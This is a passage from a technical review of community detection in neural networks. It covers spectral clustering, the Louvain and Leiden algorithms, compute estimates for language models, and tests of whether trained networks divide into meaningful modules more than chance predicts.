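3. Describe each node by its k numbers, one from each list.
4. Sort these points into k groups with k-means, which places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

The reason this works is that each solution satisfies

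λ = Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σ dᵢfᵢ²

with the first sum over all edges and the second over all nodes. A small λ means that strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. For the two triangles, the first solution gives every node the same number and has λ = 0, so it doesn't help. The second has λ ≈ 0.20 and gives the six nodes the numbers 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1. The triangles are on opposite sides of zero, and k-means separates them easily.

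Shi and Malik noted that finding all the eigenvectors for a graph of n nodes takes on the order of n³ operations, which is impractical for large graphs. For the 4,224 channels of VGG-16, n³ is 7.5 × 10¹⁰, which a laptop could handle. For 430,080 neurons, it is 8 × 10¹⁶, and the full n × n matrix would occupy 1.5 terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

Finding communities requires only some of the eigenvectors, though. The Lanczos method finds just those with the smallest or largest λ, and Matam and Kothapalli describe it as well suited to large sparse tables. It mostly multiplies the table by a list of numbers repeatedly, and on a sparse graph each multiplication takes time proportional to the number of edges.

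The amount of computation also depends on the number of communities. Filan and colleagues used 12. With 5,000, a single round of k-means on the Llama neurons would compare 430,080 points with 5,000 centres along 5,000 dimensions, which takes about 10¹³ multiplications. A GPU can do that quickly, but k-means needs many rounds and many random starts. Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable for ImageNet classifiers such as VGG-16, and raised the number of starts from 10 to 100. They also repeated the whole procedure on 100 shuffled versions of each network as a null model.

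Their experience shows that claims about how much computation a method needs should be checked. They had also tried to train networks to form clearer communities, which requires computing eigenvalues during training, but they used only a small network because the computation was so heavy. According to a footnote, most of that computation was due to a coding problem they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish.

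### The Louvain algorithm

For graphs with millions of nodes, most researchers use the Louvain algorithm or its successor, Leiden. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, designed Louvain to find divisions with high modularity. It works as follows:

1. Put every node in a community of its own.
2. Take the nodes one at a time. For each, compute how much modularity would rise if the node joined the community of one of its neighbours, and make the best move if there is a gain. Go through the nodes repeatedly until no move helps.
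3. Turn each community into a single node, and add up the edge weights between communities to get the new edges.
4. Repeat from step 2 on the smaller graph until nothing changes.

The gain from moving a lone node i into community C is

ΔQ = k(i, C)/m − K(C) · kᵢ/(2m²)

where k(i, C) is the weight of the edges from i to C, K(C) is the sum of the degrees in C, kᵢ is the degree of i, and m is the total edge weight of the graph. In the two joined triangles, m = 7. Suppose the two outer corners of the left triangle have already merged, and it is the turn of the node at the left end of the bridge. Joining them gains 2/7 − (4 × 3)/98 ≈ 0.16. Joining the node across the bridge would gain only 1/7 − (3 × 3)/98 ≈ 0.05, so the node stays with its triangle.

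Each decision uses only the node's own edges and a few running totals, so one sweep takes time proportional to the number of edges. The graph shrinks so fast that the first round takes most of the time. Blondel and colleagues divided a graph of 325,000 web pages in 3 seconds, while an earlier algorithm took 84 minutes. They divided a graph of 118 million pages and about a billion links in 152 minutes on a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory, and concluded that storage rather than time limited the size of graph they could handle.

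### The Leiden algorithm

Louvain can put two unconnected groups of nodes in the same community, and a researcher who tried to name that community's function would be describing two groups as if they were one. This can happen when the only node linking two halves of a community moves elsewhere. The halves are then disconnected, but moving any single remaining node may not improve the partition. Step 3 then fuses the halves into a single node, and later rounds cannot separate them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected in this way and up to 25% were badly connected.

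Their Leiden algorithm adds a step before the merging. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and joins them into well-connected subgroups, choosing at random among the joins that improve the score and favouring larger improvements. It turns these subgroups, rather than the whole communities, into the nodes of the smaller graph. Subgroups from the same community start the next round together, but each can leave on its own. This guarantees that every final community is connected.

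Leiden is also faster than Louvain, because after the first sweep it revisits only nodes whose neighbours have moved. Traag and colleagues ran both on a computer with 64 processors and a terabyte of memory. On an artificial graph with ten million nodes and hard-to-find communities, Louvain's first iteration took almost two and a half days, while Leiden's took less than ten minutes.

However, Leiden can need many iterations before one leaves the division unchanged. On a graph of 9.8 million scientific publications, it needed more than 750 on average. The first iteration took about two minutes and later ones about 40 seconds, so a full run takes about eight hours.

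Shilov and colleagues used Leiden with a different score from modularity, the Constant Potts Model:

H = Σ [e(c) − γ · n(c)(n(c) − 1)/2]

Here e(c) is the total edge weight inside community c, n(c) is its number of nodes, and γ sets how finely the algorithm divides the graph. Each community's term depends only on that community, so the two joined triangles remain separate at γ = 0.5 however large the rest of the graph is, whereas modularity would merge them. This is an important advantage in a graph of hundreds of thousands of neurons, where some of the interesting groups have six members.

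At a given γ, Leiden puts each neuron in exactly one community, so a neuron that takes part in two mechanisms can be grouped correctly for only one of them. After the partition, the researchers removed 17 neurons that were important on more than a fifth of all texts and discarded communities with more than 128 neurons.

### Where the computing time goes

Even the 2017 method would be affordable on a large model. Suppose one applied it to a single feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream standing in for both the previous layer and the next one. With 100 communities, 200 rounds and 10 random starts, computing the membership probabilities takes

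14,336 × 100 × 8,192 × 200 × 10 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ operations

and updating τ and τ′ takes about as many again. An ordinary processor doing 10¹¹ operations per second would finish in about eight minutes. What stands in the way of the 2017 method is the lack of a suitable graph.

Shilov and colleagues don't report running times, hardware or the number of edges for their own method, so its cost has to be estimated. The rough estimates below assume texts of 200 tokens, the GPU speed used above, and a graph in which each neuron has 1,000 edges on average.

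| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Scoring the neurons on 10 million texts | 44 GPU hours |
| Counting joint appearances | under an hour on one processor core |
| One Leiden iteration at each of six values of γ | 25 minutes |
| Testing 100 communities per text on 10 million new texts | 200 GPU hours |

Scoring takes so much compute because each text passes through all eight billion weights. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, and a backward pass takes up to two more. Together they take up to about 6.4 × 10¹² operations per text, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for all the texts.

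Counting takes little computation by comparison, about 10¹¹ additions. A table of all pairs would need 370 gigabytes, but a program can count one pair of layers at a time, which takes less than one gigabyte.

The estimate for Leiden scales up the two minutes that Traag and colleagues measured for the first iteration on their graph of publications, which has about 104 million edges. It is the least certain estimate because the number of edges in the Llama graph is unknown. Each edge requires at least five joint appearances, so there can be at most 1.1 × 10¹¹ / 5, or 22 billion, edges. At the same speed, one iteration on a graph of that size would take about seven hours, provided the graph fits in memory. Hundreds of iterations would take months, but the strict cut-offs make a graph anywhere near that size unlikely.

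Testing the communities probably takes the most compute. To find out whether a community is necessary and sufficient, Shilov and colleagues ran the model with three different ablations for every unbroken stretch of the community's list of layers. That means 18 runs for a community in three layers, which has six such stretches, and 360 runs for one in 15 layers, which has 120.

Each run can be short, because the ablations affect only the last position and the program can reuse its results for the earlier ones. Scoring a 200-token text takes as much compute as 400 of these short runs, which is enough to test only 22 three-layer communities. The researchers tested a community on every text where at least one of its neurons was in the top five, so with 150 such neurons and six divisions of the graph, a text could have up to 900 candidates. Testing 900 per text would take 1,800 GPU hours, or 200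 times as long without reusing earlier results.

Larger models would require more computation, but the amount would still be feasible. Llama-3.1-70B has about nine times as many weights and 2.3 million feed-forward neurons in 80 layers. Its layers are twice as wide, so the average neuron would be among the top five in its layer half as often, and seeing it equally often would take twice as many texts. Scoring would then take about 800 GPU hours. The number of possible neuron pairs would grow 28-fold, but each text would add only 79,800 joint appearances, about seven times as many as before.

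## Do large trained networks divide into communities more than chance predicts?

Community detection algorithms divide even random graphs, so one has to compare how well a trained network divides with how well a similar network would divide by chance. Filan and colleagues made this comparison for networks ranging from small digit classifiers to six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All six ImageNet models divided better than chance, but most only slightly.

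### Reading the n-cut

The n-cut adds up the share of connection weight that leaves each community. Filan and colleagues used 12 communities, so dividing their n-cuts by 12 gives the average share. An n-cut of 10 means that, on average, 83% of a community's connection weight leaves it.

If no connection crossed between communities, the n-cut would be 0. If the 12 communities had equal total weight and connections were independent of community, 11/12 of each community's weight would be on connections to other communities, and the n-cut would be 11.

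The average gives every community the same influence, however few neurons it contains. A few tiny, nearly isolated groups can therefore lower the score a lot while the rest of the network stays undivided. Some networks that Filan and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large squared weights, had n-cuts near zero because small groups had almost separated from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. That is understandable, but the score therefore partly determined which L2 networks they reported.

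### Shuffled copies as a null model

Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each fully connected network and randomly shuffled the weights within each layer's weight matrix. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edge weights between channels. They call a network *absolutely* clusterable if its n-cut is low, and *relatively* clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

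In the earlier example, hidden neurons A and B connect to inputs 1 and 2, and C and D connect to inputs 3 and 4, so eight of the 16 possible connections exist. Shuffling the table can produce 12,870 arrangements, and only 18 of them split the eight nodes into two equal halves with no connection between them. This network would therefore almost certainly be more cleanly divided than all 50 of its shuffled copies.

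A network that divides into communities more strongly than all 50 copies has a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02. This is the lowest p-value possible with 50 copies, so Filan and colleagues counted how many networks reached it.

Modularity's built-in null model suits layered networks badly because it assumes that any two nodes could share an edge. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) shows that when Louvain maximises modularity on such networks, it breaks up visually obvious modules and finds few communities that span the network's full depth. Shuffling within layers avoids this problem.

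However, shuffling also changes how strongly each neuron connects to the rest of the network. A neuron with ten large weights may have only one after the shuffle. A trained network can therefore differ from its shuffled copies because a few neurons have much stronger connections than the others, even if it has no communities.

### Small networks

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained these networks for 20 passes through the data, then for another 20 while gradually pruning 90% of the weights. They also trained small convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels, and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Some networks had dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

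The table shows some of the results, with five networks per row. The first five rows are for digits and the last four for CIFAR-10.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
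| Fully connected, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout and L2 penalty, unpruned | 8.36 | 8.25 | 1 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout and L2 penalty, pruned | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

The fully connected networks reliably divided into communities more than chance predicts, unless they were trained with an L1 or L2 penalty, but the communities were weak. In the pruned networks without dropout, 74% of the weight leaves the average community, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the figures are 70% and 77%.

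The convolutional results are much less consistent. Among the small networks trained on digits or clothing, no pruned network beat all its copies, and unpruned networks did so reliably only with an L2 penalty. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded reliably only with both dropout and pruning. Dropout is standard practice, but the researchers point out that pruning is not. With dropout and an L2 penalty but no pruning, only one network in five succeeded.

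Several trained networks have far *higher* n-cuts than their shuffled copies. This is probably because the penalties and training leave a few very large weights, most of them attached to the same few neurons, which makes the trained network hard to divide. Shuffling scatters the large weights and leaves small groups that an algorithm can easily cut off. If so, the comparison makes these networks look less clusterable than they are, and the failures are also weak evidence.

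The L1 result shows that pushing weights towards zero won't necessarily divide a network into separate parts. This is notable because Watanabe and colleagues trained their networks with an L1 penalty to make communities easier to find. The result doesn't refute their method, which groups neurons with similar connections and doesn't require a low n-cut.

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that harder data could reverse the result. Of ten fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, one was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The ten networks classified poorly, averaging 42% accuracy. Even the networks in that paper that were more clusterable than their shuffled copies were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

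### Where the structure comes from

Filan and colleagues tested whether the training procedure creates communities regardless of the data. They first trained 20 networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks failed to learn the labels, and none had a lower n-cut than all its copies. The researchers then trained networks for longer on only 3,000 images. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and had lower n-cuts than their copies, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15.

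So relative clusterability comes with learning, even if what the network learns has no meaningful parts. Random labels contain no sub-tasks, yet networks trained on them exceeded chance clusterability by slightly more than comparable digit classifiers did. Relative clusterability therefore doesn't show that a network's communities correspond to anything a person would recognise.

The results were more encouraging in another experiment, where researchers trained networks to add two digits placed side by side and give only the last digit of the sum. A network can do much of this by processing the two digits separately. As a control, the researchers trained other networks to identify the digit in pairs of identical digits. After pruning, the n-cuts of the adding networks were 0.72 below those of their copies, compared with 0.11 for the control networks. With clothing instead of digits, the difference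 between the two groups almost disappeared (0.41 against 0.35).

The result also depends on the number of communities. With 4, 7 or 10 communities, most pruned digit and clothing classifiers still divided better than all their shuffled copies, but with two communities none of 40 did. The best way to split such a network in two is probably to separate the early layers from the late ones, which cuts only one layer's connections. Copies shuffled within layers can be split the same way, so they divide just as well.

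### ImageNet classifiers

For ImageNet, Filan and colleagues downloaded six trained models and compared each with 100 shuffled copies. The last two columns of the table show the n-cuts divided by 12.

| Model | n-cut | Average n-cut of copies | Weight leaving the average community | Same for copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
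| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Five of the models have a lower n-cut than all 100 of their copies. Inception-V3 has a p-value of 0.02 because one copy had an n-cut at least as low. The result is statistically clear. ResNet-50's n-cut, for example, is dozens of standard deviations below the average of its copies.

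In ResNet-50, however, training reduced the share of weight leaving the average community by only half a percentage point. This difference spans so many standard deviations because the copies all have almost the same n-cut. Even in ResNet-18, where the difference is largest, about two thirds of the weight still leaves the average community. Describing what each community does while ignoring the connections between them would leave out most of the network.

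ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 look well divided in absolute terms, but so do their shuffled copies, so the division comes mainly from the architecture. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its modular design. Depth alone can also produce a low n-cut. If a chain of 49 layers has the same total weight between each pair of neighbouring layers, dividing it into 12 blocks of about four layers cuts 11 of the 48 sets of connections. On average, only about 23% of a block's connection weight then goes to other blocks, even if every individual weight is random. Such blocks are communities by the n-cut measure, but they show little beyond the order of the layers.

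Six models are also a small sample. Each was trained only once, so these results can't be used to estimate how much the n-cut varies between training runs of the same architecture. It is also unclear why unpruned ImageNet models beat chance when most of the unpruned VGGs on CIFAR-10 did not.

### Do repeated runs agree?

Filan and colleagues needed 100 random starts for the less stable ImageNet models. Using that many makes finding a good division more likely, but it doesn't show whether divisions that group the neurons differently score almost as well. If some do, that would be a problem for an explanation based on only one division.

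*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures agreement directly on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The nodes of its graph are attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention part. Two heads are linked if the analysis found at least one channel through which one affects the other. The largest connected part of the graph has 133 of the 144 heads and 717 links.

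Ten runs of Louvain with different seeds gave five communities nine times and six once. The paper compares the divisions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement. The first run's agreement with the others averaged 0.84, with a low of 0.67. So most heads are grouped with the same heads across runs, but a fair number change communities.

Another option is to merge the runs. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) describes running Louvain 100 times, counting how often each pair of nodes lands in the same community, and grouping the nodes by those counts. This gives a single, more stable grouping, but unless the researchers also report the counts, readers can't tell which communities appeared in nearly every run and which combine conflicting results from different runs.

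### Transformers

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied Filan and colleagues' method to DeiT-III, a transformer image classifier. Zhang treated each of the model's 12 feed-forward blocks as a separate graph with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, divided each graph into 12 communities using 100 starts, and compared it with 20 shuffled copies.

On average, the n-cut was 0.27 lower than in the copies, which varied by only about 0.002. This effect is again clear but small, lowering the share of weight that leaves the average community by 2.3 percentage points. The difference in n-cut was larger in the first three blocks (0.45) than in the later ones, and fell to 0.10 in the ninth.

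Pruning 90% of the weights and retraining increased the average gap to 1.03, or 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 83.7% to 61.5%. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and kept the pruned positions fixed, the gap shrank to 0.48, so about half of it came from which weights were missing. Some of the extra separation may also come from very small communities, because about 40% of the communities in the pruned model contained less than 1% of their block's nodes, up from 20% in the original.

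DeiT-III seems to be the only transformer tested for more community structure than chance predicts. Zhang's graphs cover one block at a time and leave out attention, so they don't show whether a whole transformer divides into communities. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the neurons of a language model. Shilov and colleagues' graph of Llama-3.1-8B doesn't provide one because it leaves out the weights.

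The GPT-2 study comes closest to answering this question, though it divides heads, not neurons. Its division has a modularity of 0.283. The heads have about 11 links each on average, and by McDiarmid and Skerman's result, the highest modularity of a random graph that dense is roughly 1/√11 ≈ 0.3. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude and doesn't account for the different weights of the links in the GPT-2 graph, but it is close enough to 0.283 that the score alone is no evidence of communities.

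The communities' contents are better evidence. GPT-2 has five known induction heads, which help it continue a repeated passage by finding what followed the same word earlier. In all ten runs, the five were in the same community. Five heads picked at random from the 133 would share a community only about 0.2% of the time. This at least suggests that the graph groups some heads by function, whatever its modularity.

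### Do the communities have a function?

Even if a network's weights divide into groups only slightly better than chance, those groups could still do distinct jobs. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on fully connected networks, small convolutional networks, VGGs and a ResNet. The study divided small networks into 16 communities and ImageNet models into 32, using either the weights or correlations between the neurons' outputs, and then split each community by layer.

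The first test measured each community's importance by ablating it and recording the drop in accuracy. This drop was ranked against the drops from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer, and the rank was converted into a number p between 0 and 1. A low p means ablating the community reduced accuracy more than ablating almost all the random groups. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p over all communities in a network, and would be about 0.98 if the communities were no different from random groups.

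For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the statistic was 2.54 when the whole network was divided by its weights. Ablating a community did roughly 50% more damage on average than ablating a random group, a substantial effect given how weakly the network's weights separate into communities.

ResNet-18 gave a more mixed result. Its statistic was 1.42, also above chance, but its average community did about 14% less damage than a random group. Both can be true because the logarithm gives the most damaging groups a large weight. A group that does more damage than all 19 random ones contributes 3.69 to the average, and a group that does less than all of them contributes 0.03. If half the communities ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be 1.86 even though their average rank would be in the middle. Hod and colleagues accordingly present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying.

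They then tested coherence, which is whether the neurons in a group respond to the same thing. For each group, they adjusted the pixels of an image to maximize the group's total response. If one image can excite all the neurons strongly, they probably detect related features. Communities usually responded slightly more strongly than random groups, by about 9% in VGG-16.

However, there was little evidence that the communities specialised in particular classes. Ablating a group of neurons that specialised in dogs should reduce accuracy on dogs much more than on cars. In VGG-16, ablating a community reduced accuracy more evenly across classes than ablating a random group did. The one exception among the smaller networks was a VGG trained on CIFAR-10.

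The experiments also don't test everything a community explanation claims. Hod and colleagues tested a community's neurons one layer at a time, so they didn't check whether neurons in different layers of the same community work together. Their methods don't identify a group's task or how groups relate to each other, either.

Dividing networks by their weights worked about as well as dividing them by their behaviour. If this also held for language models, finding communities would take much less computation, because the weights are available without running the model on millions of texts.

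### Separate weights, shared functions

Clearer communities in the weights do not always mean a clearer division of labour. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tests the relationship in hand-designed networks, where the researchers could choose how sparsely the parts connected. More separation led to more specialisation, but the separation had to be extreme; a network with moderately high separation could have almost no specialisation. The ImageNet classifiers are nowhere near that extreme, with the possible exception of the two deepest, whose low n-cuts come from their architecture.

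Zhang's results for a much larger network are similar. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when every other node has its average value. These sets contained on average 15.0% of the nodes in the original DeiT-III and 15.8% in the model with 90% of its weights pruned, and the sets for different classes overlapped at least as much in the pruned model. The pruned model's weights were almost four times as separated relative to chance as the original's, but its decisions involved no fewer nodes.

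Another reason for caution is that duplicate neurons may raise modularity scores. Lange and colleagues expected dropout to make their digit classifiers less modular, because randomly disabling neurons during training should spread the computation across more of them. Instead, dropout increased modularity more than any other method they tried. The number of communities barely changed, and they concluded that the neurons within each community had become near-copies of each other. They suggest that this may also explain the effect of dropout on the n-cut. If so, the pruned digit classifiers with dropout score so well partly because they contain duplicates. Grouping duplicates makes a network simpler to describe, but it doesn't show that different communities perform different parts of the task.

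### Inputs and outputs give different groups

Lange and colleagues grouped the neurons in their digit classifiers by what drives them (upstream information) and, separately, by their effect on the output (downstream information). The two sets of groups rarely matched. The researchers ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks to see what training had contributed.

The upstream measures agreed with each other only after training, whereas much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks. Agreement between several measures is therefore weak evidence that training produced the communities, unless one also checks an untrained network.

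The mismatch may also explain why Hod and colleagues found groups whose neurons respond to the same image features but don't serve particular classes. Responding to shared features concerns a group's inputs, while serving a class concerns its outputs, so someone who labels a community only from the images that activate it could easily be wrong about what it contributes to the network's answer.

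## What goes wrong when the data have many correlated dimensions?

The first community explanations were for networks with few inputs and few neurons. Describing what a community does takes more computation when there are more inputs. The inputs in real data sets also tend to carry overlapping information, so a network can use one in place of another. This overlap is the more serious problem because faster computers don't remove it.

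Watanabe and colleagues used these real and image data sets in 2017 and 2018:

| Data | One example | Input values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese municipalities (2017) | Statistics on one of 1,905 towns | 24 | 18 other statistics |
| Food prices (April 2018) | Price indices of taro, radish and carrot over 36 months | 108 | The three indices in the next month |
| Diagrams (April 2018) | A picture of 20 × 20 pixels | 400 | 10 shapes |
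| MNIST digits (October 2018) | A picture shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels | 196 | 10 digits |

MNIST pictures normally have 28 × 28 pixels, so even this standard test set lost three quarters of its dimensions. A 224 × 224 colour photograph, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 input values, 376 times as many as a diagram.

### Role vectors

In April 2018, Watanabe and colleagues began to describe each community by two lists of numbers, or role vectors. One list gives the effect of each input on the community. To measure the effect of input i, they replaced its value with its average in every training example, ran the network again, and recorded how far the outputs of the community's neurons moved:

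v_in(i, c) = √( Σₙ Σₖ (oₖ(n) − zₖ(n))² / N )

Here N is the number of examples, k indexes the neurons in community c, oₖ(n) is the normal output of neuron k on example n, and zₖ(n) is its output after the replacement.

The other list gives the community's effect on each output j of the network. For this they set all the community's neurons to their average outputs, which is an ablation, and recorded how far the network's output moved from yⱼ(n) to zⱼ(n):

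v_out(c, j) = √( Σₙ (yⱼ(n) − zⱼ(n))² / N )

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The community has two neurons, P = 2x₁ and Q = x₁ + x₂, and the network's output is y = P − Q. Setting x₁ to its average of 0.5 changes P by 1 and Q by 0.5 in every example, so the effect of x₁ on the community is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12. Setting x₂ to 0.5 changes only Q, so its effect is 0.5. The original outputs on the four examples are 0, −1, 1 and 0. Setting both neurons to their average of 1 makes every output 0, so the community's effect on the output is √(2/4) ≈ 0.71.

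These numbers correctly show that the community relies on x₁ about twice as much as on x₂. But the output is x₁ − x₂, so increasing x₁ raises it and increasing x₂ lowers it. Squaring the differences removes the signs of these effects, so nobody could recover them from the role vectors.

### What each extra input costs

Measuring the effect of each input takes one extra run through the data. The diagrams need 400 extra runs, or four million evaluations of a tiny network for the 10,000 training pictures. Colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels need 150,528 runs. VGG-16 performs about 31 billion operations per photograph, so at the GPU speed assumed earlier, the runs would take a little over three hours for 1,000 photographs and nearly six months for all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, but a sample should be enough. Measuring effects on the outputs takes much less computation, because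 one run per community gives its effect on every output.

In October 2018, Watanabe replaced both measurements with correlations. The effect of an input on a neuron was now measured by the correlation between their values across the data, and the effect of a neuron on an output was measured the same way. All of these correlations can be computed in one run through the data. They also have signs, so on MNIST one could see that a group responds positively to the shape of a 6 and negatively to the shape of a 7.

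But a correlation doesn't measure influence. In the example above, the correlation between Q and the output is exactly 0, although the network subtracts Q directly and setting Q to its average changes the output by 0.71. The opposite error, a strong correlation without influence, is likely when inputs are correlated with each other. A neuron that uses only a town's population will also correlate strongly with the town's number of households.

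### When one input can replace another

In 2017, Watanabe and colleagues also tested how correlated inputs affect the link between modularity and error on new data. They started with three independent parts of five inputs each. Across 300 small networks, the correlation between modularity and error was R = −0.58. A negative correlation makes sense because connections between independent parts can only fit noise.

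They then mixed the inputs of the first part into the other two. Each input of those two parts became

x = (1 − α) · z + α · z′

where z is its own random value and z′ is the matching input of the first part. The number α is a mixing weight. It is easy to mistake for a correlation, but the correlation between the matching inputs is α / √((1 − α)² + α²), which is higher:

| Mixing weight α | Correlation between matching inputs | R between modularity and error |
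|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | −0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.14 |

Modularity still tracks the error when matching inputs are moderately correlated, at 0.71, but the link weakens at 0.83 and is gone at 0.97. The positive value in the last row has a p-value of 0.018, which is weak evidence when ten settings were tested, so it is best read as roughly zero. The jump to −0.72 at α = 0.1 is larger than sampling error in 300 networks would usually produce, and nothing in the set-up explains it, so small differences between rows probably mean little.

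Real data are often correlated strongly enough to cause problems. The correlation between neighbouring pixels in a photograph is typically above 0.9, and the correlation between a town's population and its labour force is probably even higher.

Suppose, for example, that inputs 1 and 6 are always equal, and a neuron needs input 6 with a weight of 1. A weight of 0.5 on each input gives the same output, and so does a weight of 1 on input 1 alone. The L1 penalty is the same for all three, so which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights. Removing weights below 0.3 leaves two edges from the even split, one of which crosses between parts of the data, but only one edge from a split of 0.8 and 0.2. These networks give the same outputs but have different graphs, so a community detection algorithm can group their neurons differently.

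Watanabe and colleagues explained this more briefly, saying that the three sets of inputs need not fall into different communities even in a well-trained network. They recommended removing strongly dependent inputs before the analysis but left the method for doing so to later work. Removing inputs is reasonable for a table of 24 statistics, but for photographs it would mean discarding most of the pixels, along with any fine detail the network uses.

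On the municipal data, the correlation between modularity and error across 300 networks was −0.028, which is indistinguishable from zero. A likely cause is overlap among the 24 inputs, which include the total population, the population aged 15 to 64, the daytime population, the labour force and the number of employed people, all of which mostly measure the size of the town. Another possible cause is the structure of the data. The artificial data had three parts, which a network could match more or less closely, but nobody knows whether the municipal data have parts at all. If they don't, modularity couldn't reflect how well a network matched them.

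Whatever the cause, Watanabe and colleagues could not use modularity to choose which of the 300 networks to explain. They instead chose the one with the smallest error on new data and drew its communities. They said that separating robust communities from sensitive ones is important, but they had no method to do it.

### Reading roles from overlapping inputs

The municipal network's communities show how correlated inputs can mislead a reader. According to the diagram, the network infers births, deaths, marriages and divorces from a group of inputs that includes the number of people moving out of town and the number of industrial establishments. These inputs probably serve as measures of town size, since large towns have more of all these things, but a reader could take the diagram to mean that emigration itself has something to do with births.

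The pathway that predicts elderly households from inputs such as the working-age population is even stranger, because the population aged 65 and over was also among the inputs. The pathway may accurately describe that one network, but another training run might have produced a network that used the elderly population and predicted just as well.

Replacing one input at a time can also hide an input's importance completely. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each is 0 or 1 equally often, and a neuron outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. Setting x₁ to 0.5 makes the sum 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 0 or 2, so the neuron's output never changes. The same is true for x₂, so both entries in the role vector are 0, although the neuron depends entirely on these two inputs. Setting both to 0.5 makes its output wrong half the time. When thousands of pixels carry overlapping information,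 replacing a single one will rarely change a neuron's output much.

The replacement also creates examples unlike any in the training data, such as a city of half a million people with only as many households as an average town. Training never constrained what the network does on such a city, so the measured effect may be a poor guide to how the network handles real cities.

The food-price experiments apply both kinds of measurement to highly correlated inputs, since a price usually changes little from one month to the next. With the April method, a community that mainly predicts the price of radish relied on the radish price one month and 23 months earlier, and on the carrot price one month earlier. Probably several months close to the 23-month mark would have predicted the price equally well, and training happened to put the weight on one of them, since there is no obvious reason why 23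 months should matter more than 24 for a seasonal vegetable.

With the October method, one group of neurons correlated most with prices one month, one year, two years and three years earlier. This description looks much more plausible, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because correlations would follow the seasons even if the network ignored most of those months.

### Which pixels, but not how

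For the diagram experiment, Watanabe and colleagues generated 1,000 noisy pictures of each of ten shapes, including a heart, a cross, a ribbon and a face, and divided every layer into ten communities. Because the inputs are pixels, each role vector can be drawn as a picture, which makes its 400 numbers easy to read.

The network clearly made little use of a community of pixels around the edge of the picture, and it used a community at the centre mostly to recognise the cross, the ribbon and the face. The cross and the ribbon have an X at the centre, whereas the face is blank there. The role vector would be large whether the network responded to the X, the blank area, or both.

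The researchers suggested that the network might choose "face" when the top of the picture has a line and the bottom doesn't, and "two lines" when both have one. But they inferred this from how they had drawn the shapes, and they said that checking it would take another method.

They also found that several communities in the same layer used similar pixels or contributed to similar shapes, which made it hard to say what any one community was for. They proposed reversing the steps by first computing a role vector for every neuron and then grouping neurons with similar roles.

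They tried this a month later. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, stacked the neurons' role vectors into a table V and approximated it by a product:

V ≈ T · U

Each row of U is a typical role, called a task, and each row of T gives the share of every task in one neuron's role. All entries are zero or positive. Unlike the earlier communities, a task can involve neurons from different layers, and a neuron can take part in several tasks.

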